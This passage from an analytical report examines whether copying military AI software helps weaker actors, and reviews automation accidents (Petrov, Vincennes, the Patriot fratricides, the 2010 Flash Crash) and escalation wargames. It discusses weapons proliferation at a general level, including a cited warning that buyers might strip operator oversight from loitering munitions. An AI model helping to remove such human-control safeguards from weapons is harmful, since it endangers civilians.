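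Copying software does not change the cost of each drone, which favours large industries. If the large force's factories could make a drone for $350 while the small force still paid $700, the large force's lead would be about 15 to 1.

However, the richest state does not always have the lowest production costs. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler 2026), quotes a manufacturer who says that building drones in the United States is 100 times more expensive, because US rules limit Chinese components in weapons. That is one company's figure, but wages differ too. A Ukrainian drone and electronics maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. Some weaker actors can buy Chinese parts and hire cheap labour, so they may pay less per drone than the Pentagon.

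Weaker actors may not need to copy the software. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone, according to Steckler, so 1,000 modules cost $300,000, or 3% of the hypothetical development cost. The price is this low because the seller spreads its development costs over many customers. Copying is therefore most valuable to groups that nobody will sell to, perhaps because they are under sanctions.

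Some of the fixed cost also recurs after the first copy. If the enemy changes its camouflage, the recognition software may stop working until somebody retrains it. Suppose updates cost $2 million a year. A force with 1,000 drones would pay another $2,000 per drone every year, unless it could steal the updates as well.

### What does not copy

*Why the Sky is not Falling* (2019), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, sums up the main objection as "access does not equal absorption". To benefit much from military AI, an armed force needs skilled people, data, computing power and an organisation that can use them together.

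According to the commentary, training an AI takes 100 million times more computing power than deploying the trained algorithm. This figure supports both sides of the argument, because the computing needed for training is a barrier to a group that has to train its own model, but a group that copies a finished one avoids nearly all of it. The second group would still need at least some of that computing power if it wanted the model to recognise something new.

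Battlefield data are hard to obtain even for rich armies. Steckler notes that the self-driving car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate. No army has anything similar for its next war. A drone at high altitude can find its position by comparing its own images with satellite images, but small drones near the ground have no equivalent images to use. Opponents also spoil the data. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat, and US Marines once evaded an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

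Skilled people are scarce too. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous technology became more available. Soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Engineers spend hours getting new software to work on drones from different factories and workshops. Units must also share radio frequencies, and at a crowded front they often jam their own side.

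Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory* explains why some armed forces overcome these problems faster than others. According to Steckler's summary, the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use the technology at scale. RSIS calls these factors financial intensity and organisational capital. Copying software reduces the need for money but not the need to reorganise.

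How much a force has to reorganise depends on its plan. A squad that uses a self-guiding drone as a more accurate grenade hardly has to change. An army that wants thousands of drones to fly under its artillery fire needs new units, radio plans and supply lines.

The US Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows that money can't always buy this kind of change. In 2014 the Army began pairing the drone with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took longer to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could, and helicopter crews were already too busy to manage it. One company stopped using its Shadows on a combat deployment. The Army still continued until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report that something isn't working.

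### Would the same bottlenecks stop a small group?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight overlapping bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his case study. He writes only about the US military, so the last column of this table is an inference about armed groups.

| Bottleneck | Example from the US military | Likely effect on a small armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition models on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | At least as severe, with cheaper cameras and computers |
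| Cultural inertia | The Army persisted with the Shadow | Weaker, since fewer careers depend on older weapons |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Very weak |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | No legislature, but perhaps a foreign sponsor with its own wishes |
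| Industrial challenges | Manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Weak for a few drones, severe for thousands |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew in 2013 but became operational only in 2019 | Few formal requirements, but more failures in combat |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Weak for single attacks, strong for coordinated ones |
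| Oversight | Pilots report waiting between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | Weak if the group ignores the laws of war |

About half of these bottlenecks come from the rules and habits of a large state, and a force can save a lot of time by relaxing them. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

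A small group would find it harder to learn this way, because skipping formal tests saves time only if a force has enough drones to find the faults in battle. By common statistical standards, engineers need about 90 flights of each version to tell a drone that hits 70% of the time from one that hits 50%. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, so it could in principle collect those 180 results in about half an hour. A group with 50 drones would run out before it knew which version was better.

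Lower legal standards help weaker actors more directly. Software that must distinguish a fighter from a farmer is much harder to build than software that finds any person. Kreps points out that even perfect recognition would not settle what a drone should do when a child walks close to its target. A group that doesn't care about the child can ignore this problem and kill people with cruder software, although it still needs a way to avoid hitting its own fighters.

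RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper by Paul O'Neill and colleagues at the British defence institute, also predicts that armed groups will adopt such weapons more readily than established militaries, especially when a stronger enemy threatens their survival. But it predicts uneven results. Even Islamic State, which once claimed 31,500 fighters, consisted of many smaller organisations that often pursued their own local aims, so one cell might learn to use a new weapon well without passing that knowledge to the others. A group that tried to buy and convert very large numbers of drones would also be easier to detect.

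### Homemade, off-the-shelf and specialised weapons

Whether copied software helps weaker actors also depends on the weapon. RUSI divides autonomous weapons into three classes, and its definition includes weapons that cannot tell one kind of target from another.

Homemade weapons, which RUSI calls "minimum viable product" systems, combine commercial parts with open-source software. To illustrate how little expertise this takes, O'Neill et al. describe cat owners who built doors that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey. One owner used a ready-made recognition algorithm, and another learned to program for the project. Recognising military vehicles can be just as narrow a task. When Islamic State held Mosul, its software would have needed to recognise only the two types of tank that Iraqi forces had, because there were no others in the city. RUSI thinks these weapons are very likely to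 spread, but considers them fragile and individually of little importance to a modern military.

Arms manufacturers sell off-the-shelf weapons such as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which is in service with six countries. These weapons are more robust and harder to counter, but buyers need money and enough organisation to maintain and use them. RUSI still expects them to spread to militaries and larger armed groups. Many keep an operator on the loop, but O'Neill and colleagues warn that a skilled buyer might be able to remove that safeguard.

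Specialised, or "boutique", weapons include uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighter jets into heavily defended airspace. They cost billions of dollars to develop, and the few states that can make them have good reasons not to share them. RUSI considers these weapons unlikely to spread but thinks they could affect stability the most, especially if a state designs them to hunt another country's nuclear forces.

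In this classification, the weapons that are easiest to copy do the least to change the balance between states. That is plausible, but the ratings are judgements based on published work and interviews with three experts. The classes can also overlap. Hundreds of fragile homemade drones may be more dangerous than a few good ones, and soldiers can capture an off-the-shelf weapon and send it to engineers to copy.

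A group that can copy a weapon also needs a good reason to use it. RUSI uses the term *adoption advantage* for a weapon that is at least as effective as the alternatives, cheaper, and easy enough to develop and deploy. Russian forces in Ukraine have hit targets with artillery within five minutes of spotting them with a drone. Automation could not shorten that time much, because the crew must still load and aim the gun and the shell must still reach the target. An armed group that already has mortars and hobby drones might reasonably spend its money on more shells rather than automation.

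### Absolute and relative gains

Even a group that can use copied software well may not improve its position against its enemy if the enemy uses the same kind of software. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the research institute CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. Suppose a weak side launches 1,000 drones, a strong side launches 10,000, and both use this navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones that reach their targets rises from 150 to 750 for the weak side and from 1,500 to 7,500 for the strong side. The weak side gets many more drones through, but the ratio is still 10 to 1, and five times as many drones now reach its own positions.

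Which of these figures matters depends on the weaker side's goal. A group trying to frighten merchant ships away from a port may need only a certain number of hits, whatever its enemy can do. A small army that must hold a province has to consider the ratio. The claim that copying strengthens weaker actors is therefore more convincing for harassment than for holding territory.

Strong states also copy from weaker ones. The US military's LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of the Iranian Shahed. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees, yet the drone was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. Steckler presents this as a rare success for fast American procurement. It also means a cheap design gives its inventor only a temporary advantage if richer rivals are willing to copy it.

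Autonomous weapons might also help strong states by making offensive wars politically easier. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that machines can replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, so fewer soldiers die and leaders face less opposition at home. Weaker actors have often relied on that opposition. An insurgent group that cannot defeat an army may still persuade voters in the army's home country that the war is not worth the deaths. If the army loses machines instead of soldiers, the group has less leverage. According to Steckler, every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot and often a crew, so for now this is more a prediction than a description of current wars.

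### How numbers change attack and defence

If both sides copy the software and build more drones, the effects may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They use *offence–defence balance* to mean how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

One of their measures is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. In an invented example, the defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million, so the value is 0.33. If the defender then spends $2 million and the attacker needs $5 million, the value rises to 0.4. The attacker now needs less for each dollar of defence, so growth in investment has favoured attack.

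Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of invasions and cyberattacks suggest that growth in both sides' resources at first favours attackers but eventually favours defenders. Small forces leave gaps in a defence, and additional troops on both sides first help the attacker get through them. With enough troops, the defender can cover every gap. Their example is the Maginot Line. France left a gap in these fortifications, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked there in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

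*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) describes the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently has a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use about 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10% of them, 25 if each finds 50%, 9 if each finds 90%, and none if each finds them all.

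In the same example, if only the attacker gets a tool that raises the share of flaws it finds from 10% to 50%, it can use 45 flaws. If the defender copies the tool, the number falls to 25, which is still more than the original 9. But if the defender can afford to run the tool for longer and finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker can use only 5. Equal access to the tool therefore helps the attacker at first, but a richer defender can end up safer than before either side had it.

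Garfinkel and Dafoe think that drone swarms may follow this pattern. Attackers would first concentrate on poorly defended targets, and defensive swarms might later become large enough to protect them all. They doubt that missile defence works this way. They also warn that predictions about attack and defence have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders.

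Nobody knows how many drones it would take before further growth in their numbers favours defence. The number could be very large, because destroying even a simple autonomous weapon can cost the defender more than the weapon is worth, according to RUSI. Until then, growth should help an armed group that raids oil terminals. But a small state that fears invasion is the defender, so growth would at first help its invader, and the state would benefit only once it had enough drones to cover its whole border.

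## Past accidents with automated systems

According to the speed claim, people will fail to catch a machine's error in time, and the error will then lead to something worse. Both have happened, though not yet in the same military accident. In the best-documented cases, people had between about one minute and half an hour to act, and how long they had does not explain very well who made the right decision.

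### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He told the BBC in 2013 that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

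Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars showed nothing, and he distrusted the warning system, which had only recently entered service. Even so, he told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that his decision was at best a 50–50 guess.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may be too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything and the leaders above him would have seen the same empty radar screens. But those leaders already feared a surprise attack, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

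Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, would probably not have reacted to this error, because it reportedly monitored for nuclear explosions, not missile launches. It has had no publicly known accidents, so we can learn little from it about how often such systems fail.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded its own data, so investigators could compare what the computers showed with what the crew said. The two began to differ within about three minutes of take-off, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

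| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian identification code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | The same civilian code; about 6,000 feet and climbing | An operator reports a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
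| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet and climbing | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, but the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet and climbing | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | Almost 13,000 feet and climbing | The captain fires, with the aircraft 10 miles away |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the device that read identification codes did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. It stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground.

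The investigators never fully explained the reports of descent. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a smaller display. The operator may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his own console but relied on his colleagues' reports because, he testified, he "had no reason to doubt them".

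The captain learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. Earlier encounters also made a military aircraft seem more likely. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the area had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners.

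The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft for the same few minutes, and its captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading straight for his ship and he was not in a gun battle, but it shows that the available data were good enough to judge correctly.

The inquiry concluded that the *Vincennes*' captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system, but the readings on the *Sides* matched the Aegis tapes. The inquiry's judgements about blame deserve less trust. It found no American negligent and said that Iran had to share responsibility, but Admiral William Crowe, who endorsed it as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

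A person was in the loop throughout, and the machine's data were correct. The accident therefore counts against the simplest version of the speed claim, in which a person stops the machine's mistake if given the chance. But speed still mattered. The inquiry observed that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate", especially in narrow waters. At its recorded speed, the airliner would have taken about 94 seconds to cover the last 10 nautical miles. The captain did not want to wait that long, because a real attacker could have fired first.

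### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications from their computers. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

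In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the designers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had also concentrated on recognising threats and given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

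The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and damaged it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Of the recorded 2003 incidents, this came closest to an exchange of fire started by a machine. Both sides belonged to the same coalition, so their commanders could quickly find out what had happened and had no reason to retaliate.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which should have prevented another automatic shot. On 2 April, a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so the order removed the safeguard and the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18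 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted how many opportunities for error there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and the two fatal shootings would mean a rate of one per 1.23 million. The true rate was higher because most aircraft never came near most units, but even a very rare error becomes likely over enough encounters.

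Automated vehicles can also cause accidents without choosing a target. In a US Navy test in 2025, a small tug was towing an uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the tug. The tug's captain was rescued from the water. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. No enemy was present, so the accident could not escalate, but in a crowded strait a foreign warship might have mistaken the same burst of speed for an attack.

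### The Flash Crash of 2010

The flash-war argument describes two automated systems responding to each other, which happened in none of these accidents but did happen in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the joint report of the two US market regulators, traces the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted protection against falling share prices and used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures based on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion.

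| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling, at a rate set to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-Mini falls about 5% |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange's software halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices stabilise, and the E-Mini soon starts to recover |
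| 2:51 | The sell program stops, having continued into a rising market |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The feedback came from the 9% rule. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought some of the contracts. They did not want to hold them for long, so they began selling, often to each other, which the regulators called "hot potato" trading. In 14 seconds just before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the total volume, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

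Each resale counted as volume, even though it brought no new long-term buyer into the market. If the traders passed 9,000 contracts among themselves three times, they would add 27,000 to the volume, and the sell program would then sell another 2,430. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle argues that the burst of trading made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price. Faster selling gave the other programs more contracts to resell to one another.

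The sell program and the high-frequency traders' programs had different owners and purposes, and nobody had designed them to work together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined trading records from that day and the three days before it. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants when few buy orders were left. On calm days, the same behaviour slightly sped up price changes without pushing the market in one direction.

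The five-second halt interrupted this feedback by stopping everyone at once for long enough to let buy orders build up again. Selling pressure eased. The regulators concluded that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and lets algorithms reset their parameters. The halt worked even though five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate what had gone wrong, and the original sell program continued afterwards.

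The trading pause covered only the E-Mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. In June, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), regulators approved a rule to halt trading in a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

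The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* claims that human intervention worsened the crash, because investors sold parts of their portfolios as prices fell. The regulators' report supports only part of this claim. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their longer-term holdings sold more than 80,000 E-Mini contracts, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000. But the single sell program made about 35,000 of those sales, and investors who sell to protect themselves are not intervening to stop a crash.

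The second part of the crash provides better evidence for the claim. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a large price change so that staff could assess the risk. Some staff then decided to trade less or leave the market. This caution was reasonable for each firm, but together these decisions left individual shares with fewer buyers when buyers were most needed, which deepened the fall.

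People may also have prevented an earlier crash. The mutual fund company had sold this many contracts only once before, according to Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*. People handled part of that earlier sale, which took five hours rather than the roughly 20 minutes it took on May 6. The claim that human intervention drove the fall is therefore fair for individual shares, which fell later, but wrong for the E-Mini.

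### Has an automated error led states to escalate?

A study in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that automated and autonomous weapons make unintended escalation more likely. Three of its cases involve drones and began with deliberate acts, including Iran's shooting down of a US Global Hawk in 2019 and a Russian fighter's attempt to dump fuel on a US Reaper in 2023, which ended in a collision.

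The third case, in February 2018, escalated the most. Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, so Israel attacked Syrian air defences, and the exchange continued until Russia intervened. These cases support the study's argument that leaders take more risks when no pilot is in danger. They don't show what happens after a machine error, because there is no sign that any of the drones malfunctioned.

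The study describes two cases of supposed machine error. One is from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijani drone operators reportedly struck civilian areas because their cameras had a narrow view and the operators had too much data to process. Both sides then attacked towns. But people were controlling the drones, the war had already begun, and both governments had other reasons to hit each other's towns, so it is hard to say how much the errors contributed to those attacks.

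The other case is Iran Air 655. The study says Aegis misidentified the airliner, but the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry contradicts this, since the system was never designed to identify types of aircraft and its data on the airliner were correct. The study's account of how Iran interpreted the attack is better supported. Iranian leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

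Washington's first explanation can't have helped. Crowe initially said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. All of this was wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported after the inquiry. A government's first information about a mistaken attack may come from the people who made the mistake.

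Iran did not openly retaliate with military force. The United States apologised and promised compensation to the families, and when the inquiry's findings came out, Iran was about to begin a ceasefire with Iraq, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Some investigators later suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie that December in revenge, but a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. So none of these cases clearly shows an automated error leading one state to escalate against another.

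### Why the record is weak evidence

That absence is only slightly reassuring. Of the military accidents described here, only the 1983 alarm and Iran Air 655 involved rival states at a time when either could have escalated. Even if half of all such accidents led to escalation, two cases would pass without any escalation one time in four. It is also debatable whether Iran Air 655 should count as an automated error.

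The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Newspapers and inquiries cover accidents that kill people, while a false track that an operator deletes after ten seconds may leave no public record. Governments can also keep embarrassing near-misses secret for decades. Omitting the harmless errors makes automation look more dangerous than it is, while omitting the secret near-misses makes it look safer, so there is no simple correction. Nuclear false alarms pose a further difficulty, since historians can study the 1983 alarm only because it did not end in nuclear war.

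The technology has changed too, since the computers in these accidents mostly followed rules that programmers had written. Investigators could trace a bad result to a particular cause, such as the 9% rule or Patriot's broad missile criteria. No case involved two opposing military systems that had both learned their behaviour from data. Such systems might avoid some of the old errors but could make new ones that are harder to trace.

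The Flash Crash comes closest to the feared interaction between military AI systems, but a financial exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that a treaty could create a similar mechanism for war. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If that measure rose too quickly, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks while continuing surveillance.

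An attacker might keep its actions just below the threshold, a weakness noted in the proposal. Each government would also have to trust that its enemy's weapons would stop. The firms that withdrew from the market in 2010 could protect themselves by pausing even if others kept trading, but an enemy that kept firing could destroy an army that paused alone.

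## Experiments and wargames with people

In an experiment, researchers can put similar people in the same imaginary crisis and change one detail for some of them, such as what players know about the enemy's AI, whether a lost aircraft had a crew, or whether a person or a computer would launch a nuclear weapon. Nobody can do the same with a real incident, for example by rerunning 3 July 1988 with different software on the *Vincennes*.

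### When the rival's AI is a mystery

*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes crisis games the institute ran in early 2023 with 29 players. Each player had at least ten years of national-security experience. The players acted as the government of Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries to limit the influence of players' views about real ones.

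The organisers assigned players at random to two groups in separate rooms. One group knew how capable Purple's AI was. The other knew that Purple had military AI, but not how good it was or how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, and Purple's moves followed a hidden script in which it escalated no matter what Green did.

| Round | What Purple does | What the players decide | Difference between the groups |
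|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a crisis with Orange | Three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from diplomatic to military | Not significant |
| 2 | Strikes an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's command network to attack | Not significant for targets or for estimates of nuclear risk |
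| 3 | Strikes Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons, and threatens to use nuclear ones | A military response | Significant: more aggressive when Purple's AI was unknown. Not significant for estimates of nuclear risk |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

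In the first round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest of six levels of response more often than players who did not know (ten times versus four). Those who did not know chose the third level more often (23 times versus 14), which CSIS interprets as an attempt to probe what Purple could do.

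In the third round, the players who knew about Purple's AI ordered limited strikes that left Purple a way out. The others ordered heavier strikes, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued that heavier strikes would end the fighting sooner and make up for what they didn't know. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about an enemy's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only after the fighting has started.

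### What 29 players can and cannot show

The lack of a significant difference in the first round is weak evidence that there was no difference. Suppose each player makes a single yes-or-no choice, such as whether to send warships. With about 15 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual target, only if the difference is as large as 25% of one group choosing yes against 75% of the other. If the true figures were 40% and 60%, the study would miss the difference about four times out of five. CSIS would have needed about 97 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

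The third-round result could be due to chance, because CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if knowing about Purple's AI had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would look significant. Players also discussed the crisis in their rooms, so one persuasive player could have influenced several answers. The result is a good reason to run the game again with more people, as CSIS recommends.

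Neither result is more than weak evidence about how speed affects escalation, because both groups faced a rival with AI and events moved at the same pace for everyone. A direct test would give half the players three minutes for each decision and the other half thirty, then compare how far they escalated. It is hard to recruit enough experienced officials for such a test, which is one reason to use language models as players.

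### A wargame at machine speed

In the wargame behind RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A government might therefore reduce human control over its weapons as a signal to the enemy, even if it doesn't need faster reactions.

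A single wargame like this can reveal a way for a crisis to escalate that planners had not considered. It can't show autonomy's effect on the risk of escalation, because there was no matching game with slower weapons. Suppose 60% of such games escalate without autonomy, and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that autonomy raises this to 90% and a 50% chance that it has no effect. After seeing one game with autonomy escalate, that person should raise the first estimate only from 50% to 60%.

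Players' explanations of why the crisis escalated are more useful than the outcome alone, but they depend on the rules of the game. Unless the game includes real software, the organisers must decide how the imaginary machines behave, and if the rules make the machines quick to retaliate, the game will produce quick retaliation. Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that games designed to simulate combat are poor tools for studying deterrence or escalation control, because military and political questions need different information.

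The main findings of RAND and CSIS conflict less than they seem to, and could both be correct. CSIS varied what people knew about a rival's AI and found little effect before the fighting began. RAND's players had fast autonomous systems of their own, and the escalation problems arose during a conflict.

### Losing a drone, losing a crew

Even if machines start an incident, leaders must still decide whether to go to war over it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examined that decision with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, whose scenario also included the loss of the four people on board.

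None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. An Army officer on one of the drone teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams instead suggested protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the complete split makes the result more convincing. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew.

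In the wargame, the loss of the crewed aircraft also involved four deaths, so the effects of the two could not be separated. To separate them, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

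The same pattern appeared in two real incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The experiments suggest that the loss of a pilot would matter, though the incidents also differed in other ways.

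According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg believes that drones create new rungs on the escalation ladder. He sees this as a benefit because a state can shoot down a drone, or lose one, without moving on to a wider war, whereas Johnson treats new rungs as a danger.

That benefit may also encourage more incidents. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The overall effect depends on whether the increase in incidents outweighs the lower risk of each one. If 30% of incidents with crewed aircraft escalated and only 5% of those with drones did, drones would cause more escalation overall only if they produced more than six times as many incidents. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

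These results apply to incidents in which people have time to respond. A person flew the imaginary Predator by remote control, and people chose every response. Two swarms that automatically return fire would do so even if only machines had been lost. The experiments weaken the idea that a fast exchange between drones would push leaders into a war, but not the idea that the exchange itself could grow before leaders heard about it.

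### Threats that a computer would carry out

A nuclear state might also give a computer the power to launch nuclear weapons in order to frighten an opponent, like a driver who tears out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on members of the British public and Members of Parliament.

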